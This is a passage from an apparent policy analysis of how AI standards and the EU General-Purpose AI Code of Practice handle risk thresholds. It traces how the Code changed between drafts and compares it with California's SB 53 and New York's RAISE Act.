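An example with invented numbers helps separate the effect of the consensus rule from these other causes. Suppose a five-member committee must decide how strict a standard should be, on a scale where 0 means no standard. The members prefer levels 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. Each accepts any level up to twice its preferred level, because any such level is at least as close to its preference as 0 is.

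| Member's preferred level | Highest level it accepts | Distance from a standard of 4 | Distance from a standard of 5 | Distance if each member sets its own level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 14 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 9 | 18 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

If every member must agree, the level cannot exceed 4, because the member that prefers 2 would rather have no standard than one above 4. If a simple majority decides, the committee settles at 5. Any lower proposal loses to 5 because the members that prefer 5, 7 and 9 vote against it, and any higher proposal loses because the members that prefer 2, 4 and 5 vote against it. Under ISO/IEC rules, committee votes need a simple majority by default, but draft standards need more support.

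Unanimity thus makes the number more lenient but doesn't remove it. To explain a standard with no number, the example needs another option, a clause such as "set and document your own level". Each member can then apply the level it prefers. Any fixed level would leave at least four of the five members worse off and none better off, so this clause beats any number under unanimity or majority rule.

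Clause 6 of ISO/IEC 42001 follows this pattern, since each organisation sets its own risk criteria. The example suggests that a committee might choose such wording because all members like it best, even if nobody threatens to block a stricter text. A process requirement can also be a concession to the most reluctant member.

The example has limits because ISO and IEC do not require unanimity. Under their ballot rules, four votes out of five are enough to approve a draft. If the only alternative were no standard, any level up to 8 could pass over the objection of the member that prefers 2, so the result would depend heavily on which level the drafters proposed. The leaders' duty to try to resolve sustained objections gives reluctant members extra influence but not a veto.

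The example also assumes that members care only about their own level, when in practice they often care what their rivals do. A company that pays for careful testing may lose customers to one that skips it, and an accident in one country can harm people in another. Suppose instead that each member cares only about the average level across all five. If members set their own levels, the average is 5.4. The three members that prefer 2, 4 and 5 would rather have a fixed standard of 5. They are a majority, but one vote short of the four needed to approve a draft.

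Members have an even stronger reason to agree on a number when their products must fit together. Roberts and Ziosi give the example of railway track, where a train cannot cross from one gauge to another. They found comparatively little demand for compatibility standards in AI, because different companies' systems seldom need to connect in that way. Standards are therefore likely to contain more fixed numbers where members need others to follow the same rule, and more process requirements where each can act alone.

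### Consensus standards with limits and specific measures

Consensus committees have agreed on many numerical safety limits for physical products. IEC 60601-1, the main safety standard for medical electrical equipment, allows no more than 10 microamperes to leak into a patient in normal use through parts suitable for direct contact with the heart. For household appliances, IEC 60335-1 limits leakage from portable earthed models to 0.75 milliamperes. A laboratory can test a product against either limit, and a manufacturer cannot comply by documenting a higher limit of its own.

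Unlike the A4 paper size, these limits on electric current concern safety. They are easier to agree on because researchers can measure how much current disturbs the heart, and different laboratories can get the same result. AI has no comparable measure of how much help with a cyberattack is too much.

Aviation's well-known limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,155 years of continuous flying, is weaker evidence. Ziosi and colleagues cite it as an example of the numerical thresholds used in high-risk industries, but their source for the conversion to years is a document from a regulator, the US Federal Aviation Administration. It does not show that a consensus committee would have chosen the same figure.

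Medical devices also have a process standard, ISO 14971, under which manufacturers set their own criteria for acceptable risk. Product standards such as IEC 60601-1 then add limits for particular hazards. Bisconti and Galisai propose a similar arrangement for AI. General standards would define test methods, and sector standards would add thresholds, such as the minimum share of sick patients that a medical triage tool must detect. AI got general standards first and still has few detailed ones.

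Some AI standards already address testing rather than management. ISO/IEC TS 12791 covers statistical measures of bias and ways to reduce it, and ISO/IEC 4213 covers performance measures for classification and related tasks. CEN and CENELEC are preparing standards for evaluating language and computer vision systems. ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, a technical report on the robustness of neural networks, lists measures such as accuracy, precision and recall, but Tamponi and colleagues consider it highly generic.

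Test methods can make results comparable without setting a pass mark. Two developers could both follow the same method correctly and score 60% and 99%. A regulator or buyer could then set a pass mark, which would be much harder without an agreed way to measure performance.

ETSI's standard on AI cybersecurity is a clearer counter-example from within the field. It began as the Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, a voluntary code that the British government published in January 2025 and intended as the basis of a global standard at ETSI. That April, ETSI published a technical specification based on the code, TS 104 223, which it then developed into European standard 304 223.

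Some of its provisions are specific. For example, developers must publish cryptographic hashes for the model components they share. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that lets the recipient check whether anyone has altered a file. Outsiders can see whether a developer has published the hashes. Other provisions are more open-ended, such as the duty to regularly review training on AI security.

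This standard shows that specific measures can survive a consensus process, but the committee started from a government text and might not have written such measures without it. It is also unclear how the standard relates to similar documents. CEN-CENELEC and ISO/IEC have their own AI cybersecurity projects, and Nannini and colleagues found no published guide to how the requirements of the different texts correspond.

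### The European standards for the AI Act

The European Commission wanted its AI Act standards to go beyond general guidance. According to Tamponi and colleagues, the Commission recognised in its request to CEN and CENELEC that providers need at least a range of technical options to suit a system's purpose, and it envisaged sector-specific specifications where appropriate. In 2024 the Commission's Joint Research Centre advised that the standards should be sufficiently prescriptive and clear. Tamponi and colleagues judged in 2025 that the planned standards still focused on covering all sectors and did not yet offer the detail requested.

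The quality management standard, EN 18286, gained harmonised status through a Commission decision and became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Providers of high-risk AI systems that follow it can therefore be presumed to conform to the requirements it covers. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first standard published in support of the Act and as not specific to any sector. The draft went to public enquiry on 30 October 2025, according to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025).

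According to Nannini and colleagues, the enquiry draft requires a provider to identify all the essential legal requirements that apply to each of its AI systems (clause 4.4.2) and to choose a way to comply with them, which may include following other harmonised standards (clause 4.4.3). The draft also covers monitoring after a system reaches the market (clause 9.4) and reporting serious incidents.

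These clauses leave providers less discretion than ISO/IEC 42001 does. A provider can choose how to meet a duty under the AI Act, but it cannot use its own risk criteria to decide that the duty does not matter. EN 18286 is still a management-system standard, and it relies on other documents for most technical detail. Nannini and colleagues argue that a provider using harmonised standards to comply will need the whole set, because the quality management standard depends on the standards for risk, data, cybersecurity and other areas.

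Much of that set is unfinished. Portail Qualité's *Fiche technique AI Act standards*, from Luxembourg's standards authorities, counts 18 published documents from the European AI committee and 35 in development. The risk-management standard, prEN 18228, is among those in development. The amending regulation that the European Union adopted in July 2026 postponed the obligations for high-risk systems that these standards are meant to support.

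CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the version of prEN 18228 released for enquiry in May, perhaps shows the pattern most clearly. It requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The wording closely follows ISO 14971, the medical device standard, and matches the "set and document your own level" clause in the bargaining example.

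The draft nevertheless constrains providers more than ISO 31000 does. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. prEN 18228 defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, and covers harm to health, safety and fundamental rights. The draft states that it is not intended for managing risks that organisations themselves face. A provider must therefore consider the harm its system could do to people, even if that harm would not damage the company.

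The draft also has chapters on test plans and test reports, testing in real-world conditions, and collecting information after a system is on the market. Providers must evaluate the risk that remains after they apply safeguards, for individual risks and for the system as a whole. An annex discusses the evidence for choosing risk criteria. An auditor could use these provisions to challenge a poorly supported threshold, but the standard gives no number to replace it. The text may still change. Nannini and colleagues report more than 400 requests for reconsideration of this draft alone.

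Other drafts may become more concrete. Nannini and colleagues report that the working draft on cybersecurity, prEN 18282, gives the example of an AI email assistant that should have permission to read messages but not to send or delete them. An outsider could check this technical restriction in the software, although an example in a draft does not bind anyone.

CEN and CENELEC's measures to speed up the work also change how members bargain over drafts. EN 18286 still went through a formal approval vote, which closed in June 2026 according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). For six of the most delayed drafts, CEN and CENELEC plan to skip that vote if the enquiry result is positive. They will then address enquiry comments only in the next version of each standard. Reluctant members will have one less chance to weaken a draft, but members that want precise limits will have to wait for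 the next version.

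## How the EU code was drafted and what changed between drafts

Thirteen people wrote the EU's code for general-purpose AI. About 1,000 others could comment on the drafts but had no vote or veto. The AI Office chose the thirteen as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups for their expertise, experience and independence, which included having no financial interests. Nine of them wrote the Safety and Security chapter, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, and Marta Ziosi. Ziosi also co-wrote two of the studies that criticise existing AI standards, which gives her an interest in how standards and codes compare.

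The chairs began work in October 2024. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) followed in November, its *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in December and its *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) in March 2025. The chairs received 427 submissions to an opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. The AI Act called for a finished code by 2 May 2025, but the final text did not appear until 10 July.

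Participants had different levels of access. Model providers and member states had dedicated workshops. In March 2025, the chairs were still planning extra workshops for civil society groups and companies that build on the models, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*.

### What expert drafting changed

Drafters in a standards committee may have to soften a clause to win votes or settle a sustained objection. The chairs of the code could keep a clause that many participants disliked or drop one that participants had asked for, and they warned in the second draft that changes based on feedback might not survive. In the bargaining example with invented numbers, the chairs could have set the level at 5 without the consent of the member that prefers 2, and they would not have needed the "set and document your own level" clause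 that every member likes best.

In *From Code to Compliance*, Prović (2025) sees this drafting process as a possible alternative to standards bodies, where participation fees can exclude smaller organisations. She also warns that consulting so many people can become a token exercise. Prović works for the AI Office, which organised the process.

Some rules were still vague for other reasons, including the lack of settled thresholds. The first draft required providers to sort dangerous capabilities into tiers of severity, but it also included questions for readers about what the tiers should be and whether a consensus on them was forming.

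The Code also had a much narrower audience than most AI standards. Its chairs assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the rules on systemic risk, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 is for any organisation that uses AI. The narrower audience alone would make specific clauses easier to write, so the drafting process does not explain all the differences between the two texts.

### From 16 commitments to ten

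The third draft had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk, and the final Code has ten. The drop is mostly due to reorganisation. The duty to assess risks throughout a model's life, the review of whether a safety framework is still adequate, and the notifications to the AI Office moved into other commitments. Documentation and publication became one commitment, and outside evaluation moved to an appendix.

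Whistleblower protection became weaker between drafts. The March 2025 draft contained a separate commitment not to retaliate against workers who give the AI Office information about systemic risks. In the final text, non-retaliation is one of seven "examples of indicators" of a healthy risk culture under Measure 8.3. Signatories must promote such a culture, but the Code does not require any single indicator. EU whistleblower law still applies, although Prović notes that it probably does not protect employees outside the EU, such as those in the United States.

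### Four clauses compared

The table compares four provisions. The "model report" is the document in which a provider gives the AI Office its risk assessment and its reasons for releasing a model.

| Provision | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation before release | "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" | Outside assessors for "a subset of the systemic risks" | Outside assessors for "all systemic risks identified", unless the model is similarly safe or safely derived from another | Outside model evaluations, with exceptions | Stricter until March, then narrower |
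| Publication | Publish safety frameworks and model reports, with redactions | Publish both "or similar documents" | Publish "where necessary to effectively enable assessment and mitigation of systemic risks" | Publish summaries "if and insofar as necessary" | Looser |
| Named systemic risks | Six | Five | Four | Four, plus a duty to look for others | Shorter and narrower |
| Performance indicators | Planned | Listed as "potential" indicators | None | None | Mostly shorter, looser where a deadline disappeared |

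The November draft required **outside evaluation** without exceptions, but it was not clearly stricter than the December draft, because a provider could have argued that almost any amount of testing was "sufficient". In December the chairs limited the duty to cases where the provider could not show that its model added no risk beyond models already on the market, or where it lacked the expertise to do the evaluation itself. A provider that searched in good faith and found no qualified assessor could rely on its own assessment and explain why.

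The March draft extended the duty to every systemic risk the provider had identified and set out when a model counted as similarly safe. For example, the new model's scores on relevant benchmarks had to be no higher than the older model's. A provider that found no assessor had to count the missing assessment as an added source of risk when deciding whether to release the model. The draft delayed the duty until 2 November 2025 because many participants thought there were too few qualified assessors. Appendix 3.5 of the final text covers only evaluations of the model, while the March draft covered risk assessment more broadly.

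The **publication** requirement became looser at every step. After the first draft, providers objected that publishing model reports was too burdensome and went beyond the AI Act. The chairs responded by allowing providers to redact more commercial information and to publish shorter documents, such as the "model cards" that companies already publish. In March they required publication only where it was necessary to assess and mitigate risk, which they said aligned the text with the Act. They also noted that publishing such documents was already common practice. The change may therefore have had little immediate effect on what companies published, but it made it harder to require a company to keep publishing.

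**The list of risks** shrank for two reasons. The first draft named cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; automated AI research; large-scale persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. Automated AI research later became part of loss of control, so providers still had to consider it. The chairs removed large-scale discrimination in March. They wrote that some of the risks they had removed were serious, but that other parts of the AI Act and other EU laws, including the data protection regulation, dealt with them better.

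The item on manipulation also narrowed. In November it covered disinformation, loss of trust in the media and the "oversimplification of knowledge", but by March it was about distorting people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm on a large scale.

The final text keeps the four remaining risks. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), signatories must also list other possible risks based on broad types, including risks to public health, fundamental rights and society. A provider might therefore still have to consider discrimination, but the Code no longer classifies it by default as a systemic risk.

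**Performance indicators** were meant to supply the detail in the first two drafts. Each commitment would lead to measures, and each measure to indicators that showed whether a provider had met it. The indicators in the December draft varied widely in usefulness. One was the percentage of risk tiers for which a provider had described safeguards or stated that none yet existed. Its target was 100%, which a provider with no safeguards could have reached by stating that for every tier.

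Other indicators would have given outsiders specific targets to check. One was for independent assessors to get access to released models within 30 days of a formal request, and another was for model reports to appear within five days of a model's release. The third draft removed all the indicators and, according to the chairs, "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead. The chairs also reported that some participants had read the indicators on company responsibilities as compulsory, which was not the intention. Even if the indicators had stayed, a provider that missed a target might not have breached the code.

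### Clauses that became more specific

Other parts of the text became stricter. The December draft required providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", the phrase used in the AI Act. The March draft set deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The chairs adapted them from the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, and participants broadly agreed that the deadlines needed clarifying. The period for keeping incident records rose from 12 months in December to 36 months in March and five years in July.

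In March, the chairs dropped a fixed six-month cycle for re-evaluating models, to avoid creating unnecessary work. They reversed that cut in the final text, which requires providers to update the model reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

The third draft required providers' cybersecurity to meet "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent", according to the European Commission's list of commitments for that draft. SL3 is the third of the five security levels in the RAND report. The final Code kept a fixed minimum but replaced the RAND level with the minimum attacker defined in its glossary.

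Under the March 2025 draft, a signatory could satisfy the measure on who in the company is responsible for systemic risk by following the relevant section of ISO/IEC 23894 or ISO 31000. Participants had asked the chairs to say which existing standards would count. The July text removed that option, leaving only the cautious recital on international standards. It presumes compliance only if the signatory adopts a particular structure, in which, for example, the executive who monitors systemic risk does not also run research or product development. A signatory can still argue that another arrangement is adequate, but following a general process standard is no longer enough on its own.

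### Legal limits and the Commission's approval

The AI Act limited what the chairs could put in the code. A code only helps providers meet duties the Act already contains, so a clause with no basis in the Act would be open to challenge. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs wrote that their work had involved "making difficult trade-offs and dealing with challenging legal constraints".

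The Act requires providers to report incidents to the AI Office, but Article 55 has no general duty to tell the public about risks. The third draft based its publication clause on the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks, which probably explains why it required publication only when necessary for those purposes. The chairs based the March commitment on non-retaliation partly on the same duty and called the commitment "modest". In their July statement, they named whistleblower protection as a remaining legal gap and recommended that the AI Office set up its own reporting channel.

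Critics had raised the question of legal limits from the start. Freshfields, a law firm, wrote that the types of risk in the first draft went beyond those identified in the Act. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* noted that the Act did not provide for the external tests in that draft. Recital 114 of the Act mentions independent external testing, but as an alternative to internal testing. The chairs cited the same recital to support requiring external assessment only in some cases.

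In a note inserted into the second draft, the AI Office suggested that the list of risks might belong in its own guidelines instead of a voluntary code. It argued that "systemic risk" must mean the same thing for all providers, including those that do not sign the code.

The finished code also needed an adequacy finding from the Commission and the AI Board, which gave the Commission a power that no participant had. Its AI Office had selected the chairs, organised the process and given the chairs legal advice, so it could raise objections long before the formal assessment. The drafts do not show which changes came from that advice, and the notes explaining the changes mostly refer to feedback from unnamed "stakeholders" or "providers".

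### Pressure from companies and civil society

The first draft required providers to send model reports to the AI Office before deciding to put a model on the market. Their main complaint was that this, together with compulsory outside assessment, would in effect require regulators to approve each release. In December the chairs moved the report's deadline to the time of release. The final text allows a further delay of up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith and receives an interim report.

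Providers also complained about paperwork. In response, the March draft removed a regular check on whether a company had followed its own safety framework. It also dropped the December draft's aim of defining risk tiers "on a fixed and comparable scale across Signatories" where possible. The chairs explained that a common scale contradicted the freedom they had given providers to define tiers differently. A common scale would have made it much easier to see whether one company accepted more risk than another.

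Civil society groups thought the chairs had conceded too much. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, called the safeguards "considerably diluted from the first draft", citing the shorter list of risks and weaker protection for whistleblowers. It also said the code largely drew on what companies already did or had promised to do, but it welcomed the new limits on when providers could exempt themselves from outside assessment. Interface (2025), a European think tank that wanted stringent third-party assessment, said the question of exemptions was still "fiercely contested" in March 2025.

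### Who signed

In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code. They include the large American developers and Mistral AI, as well as Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, IBM and ServiceNow. The Safety and Security chapter applies to fewer of them, because it covers only signatories whose models pose systemic risk. xAI signed only that chapter and must show in other ways that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

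Meta is the most prominent company to have refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, announced the decision in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the leading Chinese developers, have not signed either, but that does not necessarily mean they considered signing and decided against it.

### Whether voluntary signature brings bargaining back

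The need for signatures restored some of the bargaining that expert drafting had removed. The code would have been of little use if no major developer signed it, and the chairs loosened the rules on publication and the timing of model reports after providers objected. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the companies' leverage, since the objection to the publication rules was partly legal and the chairs might have accepted it from anyone.

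A company that can refuse to sign the code has less power than a committee member whose vote is needed. Meta's refusal did not change the text for anyone else. Refusing is also less attractive to a company than having no standard at all, because Article 55 still applies to it. If the whole project had failed, the Commission could have imposed common rules.

Signatories also have to accept the Safety and Security chapter as a whole. xAI could leave out the other two chapters, but it could not accept the rules on incident reports and reject those on outside evaluation. Most of the bargaining therefore had to happen before publication, when the chairs could weigh the objections against each other. In March they tightened the requirements for outside assessment, although providers had objected to strict mandates, and in July they removed the shortcut through ISO standards.

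Some bargaining may continue through the Signatory Taskforce, a group of signatories chaired by the AI Office that discusses how to apply the code consistently. Signatories can also withdraw. Bargaining and the possibility of withdrawal are likely to matter most for clauses with open terms such as "appropriate", since the AI Office and the companies can adjust what those clauses require without changing the text.

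## Testing the rules on safety frameworks and risk thresholds

Before releasing one of its most advanced models, a signatory must have a safety framework that explains how it decides whether the model is too risky. Many of the Code's other duties depend on this framework.

### What a framework must contain

Commitment 1 of the final text, available on the European Commission's website, requires a "state-of-the-art" framework. Under Measure 1.1, it must outline how the provider assesses and reduces systemic risk. It must also include:

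- the points in a model's life at which the provider will run quick extra tests, and its reasons for choosing them;
- the criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, including risk tiers;
- an outline of the safeguards needed at each tier;
- an estimate of when the provider will have a model that passes the highest tier its models have reached so far;
- whether and how outsiders, including governments, influence its decisions to go ahead with a model;
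- who is responsible for managing risk, and how the provider will update the framework.

The AI Office can easily check whether a framework covers these topics, but judging the content is harder. For example, one provider might run quick tests each time the computing power used in training doubles, and another only when it rises tenfold. Both could comply if they justify their choice.

A provider may give its estimate of future capabilities as a range of dates or a probability distribution, so it could choose a range too wide to be useful. However, it must explain its assumptions, and the AI Office can later compare the estimate with what happened. The provider must also consider the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" when it decides how much room for error to leave in judging a model, so a company whose models keep reaching tiers years earlier than estimated should leave more room.

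Measure 1.1 also requires a provider to confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model meets the AI Act's criterion for systemic risk, and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. Under Measure 1.4, the provider must then give the AI Office unredacted access to the framework within five business days. A provider planning a release on 29 June 2027 would have to confirm its framework by 15 June and share it by 22 June. That gives the AI Office a week to read the framework before the release, but the provider does not need the Office's approval.

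For later updates, the five days also start when the provider confirms the new text. Samwald and colleagues define "confirmed" as approved under the provider's own procedures. A slow internal approval process can therefore delay when the AI Office learns of a change.

Measure 1.3 requires providers to review their framework at least every 12 months after a model reaches the market, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to think the framework is no longer adequate or that they are not following it. The review must consider the next 12 months and list any cases in which the provider broke its own rules. The final text restored a regular check on compliance with the framework that the chairs had removed in March 2025. But Measure 1.4 only requires providers to share the framework and its updates, so the AI Office may have to ask for the review.

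### Four risks that every provider must assess

A provider cannot choose to ignore the four risks in Appendix 1.4:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks** come from models that make attacks or accidents easier or more damaging.
- **Loss of control** means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence** means enabling sophisticated attacks on a large scale, including on critical infrastructure.
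- **Harmful manipulation** means enabling someone to distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers.

The Code's list of risks that providers must assess is a specific measure. A provider that omits manipulation from its assessment breaches the Code even if its own research suggests that the risk is small. ISO/IEC 42001 has no comparable list.

The descriptions are less specific about how much danger is enough to count. A model falls under the first and third items if, for example, it "significantly" lowers the barriers for malicious actors. The Code leaves the provider to decide, when it sets its tiers, whether that means saving an expert a week of work or letting a novice do something that previously took a team.

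### Tiers, safety margins and the decision to proceed

Measure 4.1 requires a provider to define "appropriate" risk tiers for each of the four risks. The tiers must be measurable and defined in terms of what a model can do. At least one must be higher than any the model has reached. For other systemic risks, the provider may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

The Code does not specify where to set any tier, which test to measure it with or what score counts as dangerous. The provider must also add a safety margin for weaknesses in its tests, future improvements in the model and the possibility that users will get around its safeguards, but the Code only requires this margin to be "appropriate".

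Measure 3.4 requires providers to estimate the probability and severity of each harm, but lets them express the result in words such as "moderate" or "critical". A provider might measure a model's hacking ability to the nearest percentage point, describe the resulting risk as "moderate", and accept it. The AI Office could check the score, but "moderate" has no fixed meaning across companies.

The most forceful rule in this part of the Code is in Measure 4.2, which allows a provider to proceed with a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. The rule covers developing and using the model as well as selling it, so it can apply to a model a company keeps for its own staff. If the risks are unacceptable, or likely to become so soon, the provider must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before proceeding, and must restrict, withhold or withdraw the model "as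 necessary". However, the provider decides whether the risks are acceptable using its own criteria.

An invented example shows how much depends on those criteria. Two providers' models each score 50% on the same test of hacking ability. Both providers consider a model that reaches their cyber tier unacceptable until they add safeguards.

| | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tier | 30% | 80% |
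| Safety margin | 5 percentage points | 10 percentage points |
| Score at which it must act | 25% | 70% |
| Model's score | 50% | 50% |
| Result | Add safeguards and reassess | May proceed |
| Does it need a further tier? | Yes, above 50% | No, the model is below 80% |

Both providers satisfy the wording of Measures 4.1 and 4.2 if their justifications are sound. Provider B would reach a different result only with a safety margin of at least 30 points. The Code does not require a margin that large, although a provider with unreliable tests might struggle to defend a smaller one.

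Provider B must still explain how its tier ensures that both the cyber risk and the overall risk from the model are acceptable. Suppose half the tasks in the test involve breaking into systems that resemble those of real hospitals. Provider B would then have trouble explaining why a model that completes all those tasks needs no further safeguards. If the tasks are instead simple exercises for students, Provider A's tier may be needlessly strict.

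A fixed tier of 30% for every provider would avoid this disagreement, but it would rely on a single test staying informative. Developers can train models on published test questions, and an old test may be too easy for newer models. Providers that define their own tiers can update them as the evidence changes, but they can also change them to suit their commercial interests. Provider A could raise its tier to 60% after seeing the score of 50%, as long as it records the reason in the changelog that Measure 1.3 requires and can still show that the risk is acceptable.

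### The Model Report

Under Commitment 7, the provider must explain its decision to the AI Office in a Model Report. The report must contain a detailed justification for accepting the risks, including the safety margins, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also cover the model's design and intended behaviour, all relevant test results, the safeguards and their limitations, and the provider's plans for developing the model over the next six months.

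Some of these items are precise. For each relevant evaluation, the report must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. For a test of 1,000 tasks, that could be as little as 0.5% of the results, which is enough to show the AI Office what the test looked like but not enough to recalculate the score. But the AI Office can ask for a "sufficiently large number" of further samples.

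The AI Office must have access to the report by the time the provider places the model on the market, though the Code allows a limited delay. The provider may redact only what national security laws require, so it cannot remove commercial secrets as it could in a public version. Because the report can arrive on the day of release, the AI Office may not find a problem until customers are already using the model.

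The rules on updates have a similar weakness. A provider must revise its Model Report if something such as a serious incident or a better testing method seriously undermines its reasons for accepting the risks. It should finish the revision within "a reasonable amount of time" and must share the new version within five business days of confirming it. If a deliberate change to the model requires an update, the provider must complete the new assessment and report before releasing the change.

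### What the public can see

Under Measure 10.2, a provider must publish summaries of its framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". It can remove sensitive commercial information and details whose disclosure would weaken its safeguards. Exemptions also apply to models that are similarly safe to, or safer than, an accepted reference model.

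Two providers could therefore comply with this measure while one publishes a detailed summary and the other publishes nothing. The second provider would have to argue that publication would not help assess or reduce the risk. This is hard to argue when outside researchers might find mistakes in its tests, but those researchers cannot easily challenge a document they have not seen.

The table applies the five-question test to the main clauses. It omits the question about the consequences of a breach because the answer is the same for every clause: possible action under the AI Act.

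| Clause | Who sets the threshold? | Could opposites both comply? | Can an outsider check it? | What exceptions apply? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework contents (1.1) | The Code sets the topics, the provider most of the content | Yes, if they cover the same topics | Topics, yes; quality, only by judgement | None | Process requirement |
| Yearly review (1.3) | The Code: 12 months or sooner | Not on the maximum interval | Yes, with access to records | None | Specific measure on timing |
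| Access to the framework (1.4) | The Code: five business days | No | Yes, by the AI Office | None | Specific measure |
| Four named risks (Appendix 1.4) | The Code | Not on whether to assess them | Yes, by the AI Office | None | Specific measure on scope |
| Risk tiers (4.1) | The provider | Yes | The tier, yes; whether it is low enough, only by judgement | Other criteria for risks outside the four | Process requirement |
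| Decision to proceed (4.2) | The provider | Yes | Only by judging the provider's reasons | None | Process requirement |
| Model Report (7.7) | The Code: market placement | No | Yes, by the AI Office | A delay of up to 15 business days | Specific measure on timing |
| Publication (10.2) | The provider, subject to challenge | Yes | Publication, yes; whether it is necessary, only by judgement | Similarly safe or safer models | Open-ended rule on disclosure |

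### California and New York

Two American laws take the opposite approach to publication from the Code's. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's RAISE Act has the same requirement, according to the bill text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended act on 27 March 2026, and it closely follows California's law in many respects, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

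Both laws apply these duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. The framework must deal with "catastrophic risk", which both laws define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

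That definition contains numbers that the Code lacks, but it covers fewer kinds of danger. It includes help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, models that evade human control, and cyberattacks or serious crimes that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. It omits harmful manipulation, and it also seems to exclude cyberattacks that a human directs with a model's help, which the Code's description of cyber offence covers.

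The two statutes list the same ten topics for a framework, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, cybersecurity and risks from a company's internal use of its models. California requires a framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" them. New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. The New York wording makes it easier to object to a vague description, but neither law specifies what the approach should be. For example, a developer could probably comply with the clause on outside assessment by explaining that it rarely uses outside assessors.

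One of the ten topics is how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices. This could encourage developers to use documents such as ISO/IEC 42001. But the laws do not require developers to follow any particular standard, and adopting ISO/IEC 42001 would not give a developer a risk threshold.

The developers in the invented example could therefore keep their tiers of 30% and 80% under either law. Neither law has an equivalent of Measure 4.2, which forbids a provider from proceeding when it finds the risk unacceptable. A developer only has to describe how it reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. But it must comply with its framework, so a voluntary promise not to release a model above 30% becomes a legal duty.

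| Question | The Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the risk thresholds? | The provider | The developer | The developer |
| Must the company publish its framework? | A summary, if necessary | Yes, with permitted redactions | Yes, with permitted redactions |
| Who must learn of a major change, and when? | The AI Office, within five business days of approval | The public, within 30 days | The public, within 30 days |
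| Must the company stop if it finds the risk unacceptable? | Yes | Only if its framework says so | Only if its framework says so |
| What can follow if it breaks its framework? | Action under the AI Act | A civil penalty | A civil penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |

Because companies must obey their own frameworks, a company that promises little is less likely to break the law. New York's maximum penalty for a first violation is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that the framework duty covers, so the fine may matter less than the publicity. The original version of the law allowed penalties of up to $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

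A company can change its framework more easily than it can break it. Both laws require the company to publish a material change with a justification within 30 days, so it could raise a threshold, release a model and explain the change weeks later. However, it would have to publish a summary of its risk assessment by the time of release, which might reveal the change sooner. Both laws also prohibit materially false statements about how the company manages catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

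New York may add more detail through regulations. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026), a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to make rules under the act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. On 17 November 2026, Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated unit to enforce the act, according to *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026).

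For companies covered by both the Code and these laws, the American rules partly settle the question that Measure 10.2 leaves open, because a provider that has published its framework in California cannot usefully keep it secret in Europe. Measure 10.2 therefore matters most for providers below the American revenue or computing thresholds.

### How companies' frameworks compare

Companies wrote safety frameworks before any of these rules existed. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, traces the idea to 2023 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and lists twelve published frameworks, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI. The list covers the 2025 versions of the frameworks and does not include Mistral AI, although Mistral has signed the Code.

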